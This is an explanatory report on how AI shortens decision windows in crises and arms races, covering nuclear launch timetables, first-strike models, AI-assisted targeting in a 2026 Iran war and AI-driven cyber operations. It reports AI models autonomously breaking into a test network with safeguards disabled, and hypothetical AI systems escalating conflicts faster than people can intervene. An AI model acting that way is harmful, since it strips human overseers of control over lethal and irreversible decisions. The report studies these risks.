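# Decision Windows and Crisis Response in AI Competition Between States

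## What a decision window is

A decision window is the time between the first moment a government could notice a danger and the last moment a response would still change the outcome. Nuclear planners have had to deal with short decision windows since the late 1950s, when long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes. Artificial intelligence (AI) brings back the problem in military operations, where armed forces use it to sense and act faster, leaving an opponent less time to respond. It also creates time pressure in peacetime, because governments have begun to treat advanced AI as something a rival might reach first, which gives them a deadline for setting policy.

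Five steps have to fit inside the window. Somebody must detect the danger, interpret it, consult the people whose advice or consent matters, decide, and carry out the response. If the window has length W, then

detection + interpretation + consultation + decision + execution ≤ W

and the time left for the decision is W minus the other four. Sensors, telephone conferences and launch procedures take roughly as long as they take, so when W shrinks, the decision loses nearly all of the difference.

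Adding up the steps simplifies a little. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study the US Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that real deliberation moves back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do. Some steps can therefore overlap, though mostly when time pressure is low.

### A missile attack, minute by minute

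Russian land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timetable for the American response if the president wants to launch U.S. land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them in their silos.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Satellites see the rocket plumes; warning teams report how confident they are of an attack | 4 |
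| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers | 5 |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, explains the threat and the options | 1 |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | 7 |
| 17–18 | The president gives the order and proves their identity | 1 |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order | 2 |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 2 |
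| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos | 5 |

The steps take 27 minutes, and the first Russian warheads land between minute 27 and minute 30. The president has seven minutes to decide, about a quarter of the flight time.

For most of those seven minutes, the president may have only satellite data. Satellites provide the first warning by detecting heat from the missiles. Ground radars provide an independent check, but they detect the missiles only in mid-flight, 10 to 15 minutes after launch. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, explains that warning teams want both because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical principles, and warns that a president might order a launch before the radar data arrive. If the radar data arrive at minute 15, the president has two minutes to decide using both sources.

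This probably accounts for some of the spread in published estimates. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give the president less than 10 minutes to decide. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* sets aside time to rule out a false alarm and leaves the president two or three minutes at best. Ronald Reagan wrote of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip". *Munich Security Conference*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, describes a virtual-reality program that puts people in the president's place.

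The launch procedure itself can't be shortened much. A 1975 RAND Corporation report, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published, put American missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In Blair's timetable, they leave their silos five to ten minutes after it. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, half the usual time. Blair's steps other than deliberation take 20 minutes, so at that pace the president would have no time to deliberate.

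The length of a decision window depends on the response being considered, and the 27-minute deadline applies only to launching the silo missiles. In the same timetable, American submarines begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have landed. A president willing to retaliate from submarines can wait, provided that the communications and either the president or a successor survive. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always wait, and that the US has long had a policy of not relying on launching at the first warning.

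The argument for keeping the fast option is that it strengthens deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to attack because it would lose more than it gained. An attacker who cannot count on catching the missiles in their silos has less reason to try. The argument against it is that a president could use it in response to a false alarm. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display an attack. Chambers and colleagues answer that officers identified every past false alarm before the president had to make a decision. They add that a president could also make the opposite error and act too late because the evidence was not yet convincing.

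That record is reassuring up to a point. One safeguard they describe is that warning teams weigh an alarm against the state of international affairs. In a real crisis that check would do much less, because an attack would already seem plausible. And corrections can be slow. When an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button in 2018 and sent out a public missile alert, Knight-Boyle notes, the agency took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing it. A Russian missile flies for 30. (The military had detected no threat.)

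### Thirteen days

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. They argued in secret for most of a week, and on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead, which left the next move to the Soviet Union. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. If Kennedy had had only seven minutes to decide, he might well have ordered the air strike.

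A long decision window can contain very short ones. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. This was inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows in intensity or extent because of acts that nobody meant to have that effect. Kennedy held off retaliating, and the talks continued.

### Crisis windows and race windows

A missile attack, a cyberattack or a collision between warships can open a crisis window, which lasts from seconds to days. Chambers and colleagues sort nuclear decisions on a similar scale, from "highly constrained" windows of minutes to "constrained" ones of hours or a few days.

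A race window opens when one state nears an AI capability that could settle its contest with a rival. It lasts from weeks to years, and it closes when agreements, sanctions, sabotage and crash programmes can no longer change the result. The United States and China lead in AI. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, and these are some months behind the American models.

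Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI could settle such a contest through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that one state gains a decisive advantage. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent, and that others expect espionage to erase any lead. Even if these sceptics are right, a race window can still exist, because a government that believes its rival is about to pull decisively ahead will act as though it has a deadline.

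The arithmetic of the five steps still applies to AI, but with much poorer data. Missile flight times are known, whereas AI capability is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and tests of it are imprecise. A government may therefore notice a change late and then argue for months about what it has noticed. In an invented example, a rival is twelve months from a decisive capability. Intelligence agencies need four months to notice, officials need three to agree on what it means, allies need two to come round, and a verified agreement takes six to put in place. These steps take fifteen months, three more than are available, even before counting any time for the decision itself.

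### Why states race, and why they strike first

Two states can end up racing each other even if neither wants to attack. Jervis gave the classic account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he argued that policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. The others respond in kind, and the first state sees its fears confirmed. Glaser describes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* how this process can lead even states that seek only security into a spiral of competition and war.

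Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It omitted the case in which neither built. Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. General-purpose AI makes the second condition hard to meet, since the same model can help to repair a computer network or to break into it.

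Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other will. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied how that fear can reinforce itself. Two states may both prefer not to fight, but if each sees a small chance of a surprise attack by the other, each has a small reason to strike first. Each knows that the other has this reason, so each raises its estimate of the danger, which strengthens its own reason to strike. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two perfectly rational players.

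A little algebra helps here. Let F be the harm a state suffers in a war that it starts, S the greater harm in a war that the enemy starts, and p the probability that the enemy will attack. Striking costs F for certain, and waiting costs pS on average, so striking looks better only if

p > F/S

If F is 90 and S is 100, striking first is the better choice only if a state is more than 90% sure that it will otherwise be attacked. If a disarming first strike would cut F to 30, the threshold falls to 30%. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, describes the same two considerations, the size of the first-strike advantage and the certainty that the enemy's attack is otherwise inevitable. It places the Cuban missile crisis near the 90% end, because war looked so much worse than the status quo that even slight doubt about a Soviet attack favoured trying to avoid war.

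A short window makes estimates of p less reliable because nobody has time to check fears against the evidence. It also rules out the options that the inequality omits, such as a blockade or a telephone call.

A state strikes pre-emptively because it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively because it expects the other side to become much stronger later. Israel's opening air attack in the 1967 war is the usual example of pre-emption, and its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor is an example of prevention. Pre-emption belongs to crisis windows and prevention to race windows. *Striking First* notes that an imminent threat is uncertain mainly because intelligence is imperfect, while a distant threat is uncertain because the future is undecided, which better intelligence cannot change. International law has traditionally tolerated striking first only against an attack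 that is imminent and nearly certain, which rules out prevention.

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving less time for decisions in any crisis that followed. They also argue that fear of a shift in power would make a crisis more likely. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's computing projects, but they point out that Washington risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept the prospect of a decisive Soviet advantage.

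A crisis can also speed up a race. After backing down over Cuba, the Soviet Union spent the rest of the 1960s enlarging its long-range missile force, even though the same crisis had led it and the United States to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963.

### Three ways to cope

A government that cannot fit the five steps into the window can lengthen the window, do the steps faster, or do some of them beforehand.

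Earlier warning lengthens a decision window by opening it sooner, and forces that can survive an attack lengthen it by letting it close later. Chambers and colleagues recommend both. They also consider giving up the option of a prompt nuclear response to force a president to wait, but reject this because adversaries would know the option was gone.

AI seems able to speed up decisions, but the time it saves on interpretation can go back into consultation. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) took a group of experts through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table. One workshop with an assistant that did not exist is thin evidence, though the reaction is easy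 to believe.

Preparation is the oldest of the three. An officer carrying the "black book" of ready-made strike options follows the American president everywhere, and military lawyers review those options during planning so that nobody has to start from nothing in a crisis. But a prepared plan may not fit the event. Knight-Boyle reports that Strategic Command can put together a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command, occasionally ran the staff through a scenario outside their planning guidance so that they could practise reacting to something they had not foreseen.

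## How military AI shortens the time to decide in a crisis

AI can give leaders more time to decide by helping their government detect and interpret events faster, or less time by helping a rival attack faster. In a 60-minute window, for example, the other four steps might need 45 minutes, leaving 15 for the decision. If software saves 8 minutes on those steps but the rival's software cuts the window to 40 minutes, the leader has only 3 minutes to decide. Armed forces buy AI to save time on those steps, but their leaders can still end up with less time to decide because their opponents are buying it too.

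### Faster strikes

The best evidence on speed comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. The Decoder, summarising reports in the Guardian and the Washington Post, writes that Maven suggested hundreds of targets with their coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. Anthropic's Claude model works with Maven, and The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

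American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds on average. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, put the effort at nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things. Planners in 2003 had months to prepare their target lists, and a force with a finished list can work through it without fast software.

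The reduction in staff is perhaps more revealing. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven several years ago to do targeting work with 20 people that had needed 2,000 in 2003. The pace in Iran also lasted. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

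Such speed leaves the side under attack less time to decide. A thousand strikes in a day can destroy headquarters, communications and missile launchers before the leaders who depend on them can meet. A government that expects such an attack has reason to act while it still can, or to give its field commanders permission to act in advance. Iran had no nuclear weapons, however, so the war doesn't show how a nuclear-armed government would react.

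### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 182, including 168 children.

Most accounts of the cause begin with old intelligence that described the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Pentagon's targeting platform carried alerts to recheck old intelligence. Three people told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings of this kind for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

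Sources disagree about how far AI was to blame for the strike on the Iranian school. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials listed over-reliance on AI alongside outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline goes further than the officials did. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

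The mistake could have happened without AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on outdated maps. At Minab, speed probably removed the time in which somebody might have noticed the error. Defense One (2026) warned in March that the Pentagon's push for faster AI could overwhelm its planners' ability to validate data. The haste was also self-imposed, since the United States had chosen the day of the attack and the school posed no threat that required a response within minutes.

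Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures. It has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The AI verification may well help, but only if people have time to read the results.

### Warnings that arrive before anyone understands them

Software can flag an unusual military movement in seconds, but working out what it means is much harder to speed up. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether Beijing was sending a political signal, applying pressure or preparing for war.

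An earlier warning opens the decision window sooner, but Phua argues that leaders may respond before they know what is happening, because they often need less confidence to respond to an event than to interpret it. Raising readiness seems a small step compared with the risk of a surprise attack. The other side then has to interpret the response. It may see extra surveillance as target selection, or talks among allies as a coalition forming against it. The leaders now have several puzzling events to interpret instead of one, and their own response caused some of them.

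Saima Afzal writes in Foreign Policy In Focus that in at least one phase of the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, rapid detection of activity near the border set off faster alert cycles, leaving less time between observation and response. The article gives no timings, so it supports the concern but does not show how much time was lost.

A famous false alarm shows how valuable a few minutes of doubt can be. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

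A modern image classifier might well have rejected the reflection, and then Petrov would have had nothing to decide. But his best argument came from a general idea of how the United States would start a nuclear war, not from the satellite data, and he needed enough time for that idea to occur to him.

### Pressure to delegate

If a salvo will arrive in 90 seconds and an officer needs two minutes to approve the defence, the officer must approve it in advance or lose the ship. Navies accepted this logic decades ago for guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range. AI extends it to more kinds of decision, because each side that removes the approval step gives the other a reason to do the same, even if neither wants this. Denise Garcia, a political scientist, expects the pressure to reach national leaders too. In *AI in military decision-making*, she warns that leaders in a crisis between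 nuclear powers might feel compelled to authorise responses before they fully understand the situation.

The Soviet Union automated much of the process of nuclear retaliation with its Perimeter system, often known as the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the general staff, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on how much of this would have happened without a human decision.

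Rendall and colleagues treat Perimeter as a precedent for automating nuclear launches. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will control launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all would keep to them and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

Perimeter may have given Soviet leaders more time to decide. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, argued that leaders who knew retaliation would follow even if they were killed had less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. This is a reasonable argument for automating retaliation while leaving the decision to strike first to people, but it depends on sensors that do not mistake something else for a nuclear attack. Perimeter also did little to deter an attack while the Soviet Union kept it secret.

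Delegation also makes an opponent's actions harder to interpret. In the hypothetical Taiwan blockade that Chivvis and Kavanagh put to their experts, intelligence suggested that China had removed people from its decision-making. The experts could no longer tell whether a person or a machine had chosen a move, or whether an aggressive move was deliberate. China might have announced the change to show that it would not back down.

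### Automated systems that react to each other

Once both sides have delegated decisions to AI, their systems can respond to each other faster than anyone can intervene. *The Politics of Speed*, a United Nations University essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, describes how this can become a loop. One side's AI puts the likelihood of aggression at 70% and starts a defensive deployment. The other side's AI detects the deployment, classifies it as preparation for an attack and responds in kind. The first system then treats that response as confirmation of its forecast.

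An AI system can quickly overestimate the risk of attack if it treats enemy reactions to its own moves as independent evidence. Suppose it starts with a 20% estimate that the enemy is about to attack, and treats a raised alert as three times as likely before an attack as at other times. Its estimate rises to 43% after one enemy alert, 69% after two and 87% after three. The arithmetic is right if each alert is independent evidence. But if the second and third alerts were reactions to the system's own moves, they carried much less information about the enemy's plans, and the estimate should have risen much less. A person might spot this, and a machine could too if its designers had thought of it.

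Marwala calls such an escalation a "flash war". The term recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% before they largely recovered, all in well under an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel some trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Marwala adds that the more an armed force builds AI into its weapons, the less chance it has of correcting an error mid-mission.

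In a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., RAND Corporation, 2020), players handled a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. Some players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. These players delegated to send a signal, regardless of any need for speed, which is a route to escalation that theorists tend to miss. One game cannot establish how likely this is, and this one predates the language models that researchers have since used in similar simulations.

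Accidents may also provoke people more when AI is involved. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved.

### Cyberattacks without human operators

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for a model to find. The models had to break in without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives figures for three OpenAI models.

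| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before on its test networks. It had reported only in April that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

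The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of a security team matters most, because a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at evading detection. It scored 52% on those tests, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

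Real attacks show a similar mixture. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks in late September. By 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. The centre found the attacks fast, cheap and persistent, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and it thinks basic security would prevent nearly all of them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

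Fifteen hours is much longer than a missile's flight but short in a diplomatic crisis that lasts for days, and one operator could start a hundred runs for about $17,000. An intrusion into a warning or command network would leave officials less time to decide, because they would first have to check whether their own data were sound. Interpretation would therefore take longer just as the intrusion made an attack seem more likely. Rendall and colleagues consider a worse case, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems. The Zero Energy tests used a company network, and it is still unknown whether a model could break into a nuclear command system.

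### Finding hidden nuclear forces

A government can safely wait if its nuclear forces will survive an attack, and submarines and mobile missile launchers survive mainly by hiding. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry AI might locate and destroy these forces, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile.

Faster analysis of satellite images would give a mobile missile less time to move before a strike arrives. In an invented example, a truck carrying a missile drives at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and the attacker's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need two hours to find the truck in a satellite image, the image will be two and a half hours old at impact, and the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 49,000 square kilometres. If software finds the truck in five minutes, the circle shrinks to about 2,700 square kilometres.

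That is a large improvement, but 2,700 square kilometres is still far more ground than one warhead can destroy. The attacker would have to watch the truck continuously and steer the missile as the truck moved, or hit it while it was parked. The defender can respond with decoys, tunnels and more frequent moves. Submarines are even harder to find, because sea water absorbs light and radar within a short distance. This fits Fearon's view that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces.

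Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to launch their own weapons. A government cannot easily check whether a rival's software can find its missiles, and it learns that they were found only when they are destroyed.

### When striking first looks better

In the model, these fears lead a state to strike first when p > F/S, where p is the chance that the enemy attacks, F is the loss from striking first and S is the loss from being struck first. The model assumes that peace brings no loss.

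If S is 100 and AI cuts F from 60 to 30 by helping a state find and destroy more of the enemy's missiles, the threshold drops from 60% to 30%, even if the enemy's intentions have not changed.

Time enters the model if the state can check the warning before it acts. Let d be the chance that the enemy's blow lands before the check is finished, and suppose the check is perfectly reliable. A state that waits then pays S if the blow lands first, F if the check confirms the attack in time, and nothing if the alarm was false. Striking at once is better only if

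p > F / (dS + (1 − d)F)

| Chance that the blow lands first (d) | Threshold if F = 60 | Threshold if F = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no time to check) | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 46% |
| 25% | 86% | 63% |
| 0% (ample time to check) | 100% | 100% |

A state with ample time to check never gains by striking on suspicion, however attractive a first strike is. AI can lower the threshold for striking in two ways. Better tracking of enemy missiles lowers F, and faster attacks raise d, the chance of being too late. If F is 60 and d is 25%, the state must be 86% sure that an attack is coming before it strikes. If F is 30 and there is no time to check, it need only be 30% sure.

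The model treats p as a fact about the enemy, but a state that raises its own readiness also raises p. It assumes that leaders know F, but a first strike that misses two submarines may turn out nearly as bad as waiting. It leaves out that a state that expects to fall behind its rival may count peace as a loss, which would lower the threshold further. But it also omits the horror of starting a nuclear war and the chance that a general refuses the order, which have probably kept real thresholds well above anything the formula gives.

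### How AI could give leaders more time

The first argument for military AI is that it speeds up the work of intelligence analysts. In C4ISRNET's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, a US Air Force special operations commander named Conley describes software that lowered the classification of intelligence and put it in aircraft cockpits within two or three seconds. AI also let analysts share information across the intelligence community in seconds, when the normal process could take hours. Conley was praising the command's own tools, but the time saved is plausible. A president who learns of a troop movement three hours earlier has three more hours to debate the response.

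AI could also improve the discussion. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that an assistant could look for flaws in the option everyone prefers and make sure nobody has overlooked a major alternative. Groups under time pressure tend to fix on the first option they hear, and an assistant that keeps listing alternatives might counter this. The discussion would take longer, but Chivvis and Kavanagh see that as a possible benefit if it leads to a better decision.

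They also describe how this could fail. One of their experts compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger in the room, and junior analysts might hesitate to contradict it. AI also produces more material that somebody has to check. Hostile AI adds forgeries, such as the fake video in their scenario of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. The public could demand action before anyone had disproved it.

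Whether AI gives leaders more time depends partly on what sets the length of the decision window. AI doesn't shorten a ballistic missile's flight time, so any minutes it saves on detection and interpretation give the president more time to decide, provided that the president trusts the result and the warning systems are intact. In a cyberattack or an air campaign like the one in Iran, the attacker's speed sets the window, and a defender who adopts AI may only be keeping up with the attacker.

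Leaders need to develop trust in an AI system before a crisis. If they first encounter it during one, they will either use up the minutes it saves by questioning it or believe it without question. Chivvis and Kavanagh therefore emphasize training, including training on the systems adversaries use.

The effect of earlier warning also depends on whether a state's missiles would survive an attack. If they would, the state can use the extra minutes to think, but a state that fears losing its missiles may fire them sooner.

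Commanders can also use the time that AI saves to strike more targets. Maven could have let a small staff check each target in Iran more carefully while keeping to the old pace of strikes, but the United States used it to strike more than a thousand targets on the first day.

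## How people and AI models decide against a deadline

The inequality for striking first assumes that a leader weighs the odds as well in seven minutes as in seven days. Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist who has worked on proposals to change the American launch procedure, thinks that "compressed time is bad for most decisions and most people", according to Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world*.

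The usual explanation starts from Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. People who are short of time fall back on the fast kind. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), the political psychologist Rose McDermott discusses four biases that can distort a leader's judgement in a crisis: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take), the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement because the evidence makes a neat story) and the prominence effect (letting the consideration that seems most important determine the decision). The psychologist Paul Slovic sees the prominence effect in nuclear decisions, where he thinks leaders choose national security when it conflicts with the lives of distant foreigners, who are only numbers to them.

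*Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents the argument as a formal model, in which stress, bias and fear of loss increase a leader's errors and decision time reduces them. That is plausible, but a formal model cannot establish how much worse a leader's judgement becomes with each minute lost. The laboratory evidence also comes from conditions very different from a nuclear crisis. In one of Cerf's experiments, people made riskier decisions while pretending to be merchants who traded in unidentified fruit. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects using such work as a basis for "advice on the fate of the world".

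### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of IFSH built a virtual-reality program that comes closer to the real decision. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes, and demonstrated it at the Munich Security Conference in 2020. The Guardian's Julian Borger tried it in a Washington hotel and describes the experience in detail in *'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021).

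The participant sits at the president's desk in the Oval Office. A siren sounds, and an officer leads the way to a hidden lift and down to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, most likely aimed at the American missile silos, and that about 2 million Americans would die. Meanwhile, a secret service officer is talking about helicopters, and the national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general on a screen warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before a digital clock reaches zero. The clock showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds when Borger first looked, but briefings use up part of that time. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, puts the time for the decision at seven minutes, as does Blair's timetable.

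A military aide then lays out three sheets of paper, each with a different strike option and none with the option of not launching. The smallest strike would kill 5 to 15 million Russians, the next 10 to 25 million, and the largest 30 to 45 million.

Borger spent the first few minutes straining to hear over the siren before remembering that a president can order it turned off. Nobody could say whether a cyberattack had caused the warning. Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike only after the first warheads had landed and proved the attack real. Chambers and colleagues say that a president can always wait like this, but few of the other participants did.

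Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two "controlled observations". The Financial Times reported that 90% of the 79 people in the controlled experiment launched, while Riles puts the share at two-thirds. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two figures probably cover different groups. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that most participants had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond.

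Afterwards, participants told Weiner they had wanted more information but felt pressure to decide anyway. Weiner suspects that some chose an option just to get the experience over with. Weiner told Riles that participants also fell back on familiar phrases and institutional habits, and tried harder to protect military assets than human lives. Everyone in the room was talking about the silos, and this focus on military assets over lives fits the prominence effect quite well.

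Weiner and Kütt do not appear to have published a full paper on the experiment, although the Princeton programme expected results in 2024. They did deposit transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews (Weiner and Kütt, 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*), but delayed their release until December 2025.

### The clock and the list of options

The high launch rate may not be due to the countdown, because participants also faced a siren, several people talking at once and a list that contained only strikes. To isolate the effect of time, Weiner and Kütt would have needed a second group that faced the same attack without the countdown, and their public accounts of the design mention no such group. *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (Weiner, 2020) describes the aim as studying decisions in a crisis involving land-based missiles. Critics argue that the vulnerability of these missiles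 pushes presidents to launch on warning.

That vulnerability makes it hard to isolate the effect of time pressure, because the countdown both limits the time for thought and marks the moment at which the silo missiles are lost. A president with three days to think might still launch at the end of them to avoid losing the missiles. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group a short countdown with no loss at the end, and another group a long countdown that ends in the loss of the missiles.

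There is better evidence that the list of options affects the choice. In a survey experiment by Weiner, more people declined to launch a nuclear strike when told explicitly that they could than when the list contained only strikes. Many of the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that these people wanted to refuse all along but had not thought to ask for an option that wasn't listed, as Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports.

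Giving people a list of options can also make them more likely to choose a strike. Slovic and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, offered people three choices in a hypothetical war with Iran: no strike, a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, or one that would kill two million. More people chose the smaller bomb than when they had only one bomb to accept or reject. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. Shops use it when they price a medium popcorn so that the large one looks like a bargain.

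Survey respondents are not under time pressure, yet their support for nuclear use is high. In the 2017 study that started this line of research, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that about 56% of respondents approved of killing 100,000 Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon to save 20,000 American troops, and about 48% still approved when the number of civilians was two million. Iran had not fired a nuclear weapon at anyone in that scenario. These figures aren't comparable with those from the Nuclear Biscuit, but they make it hard to attribute the launches there entirely to time pressure.

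Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. The proposal is unusual in that it uses none of the seven minutes available for the decision.

### A nuclear crisis played by AI models

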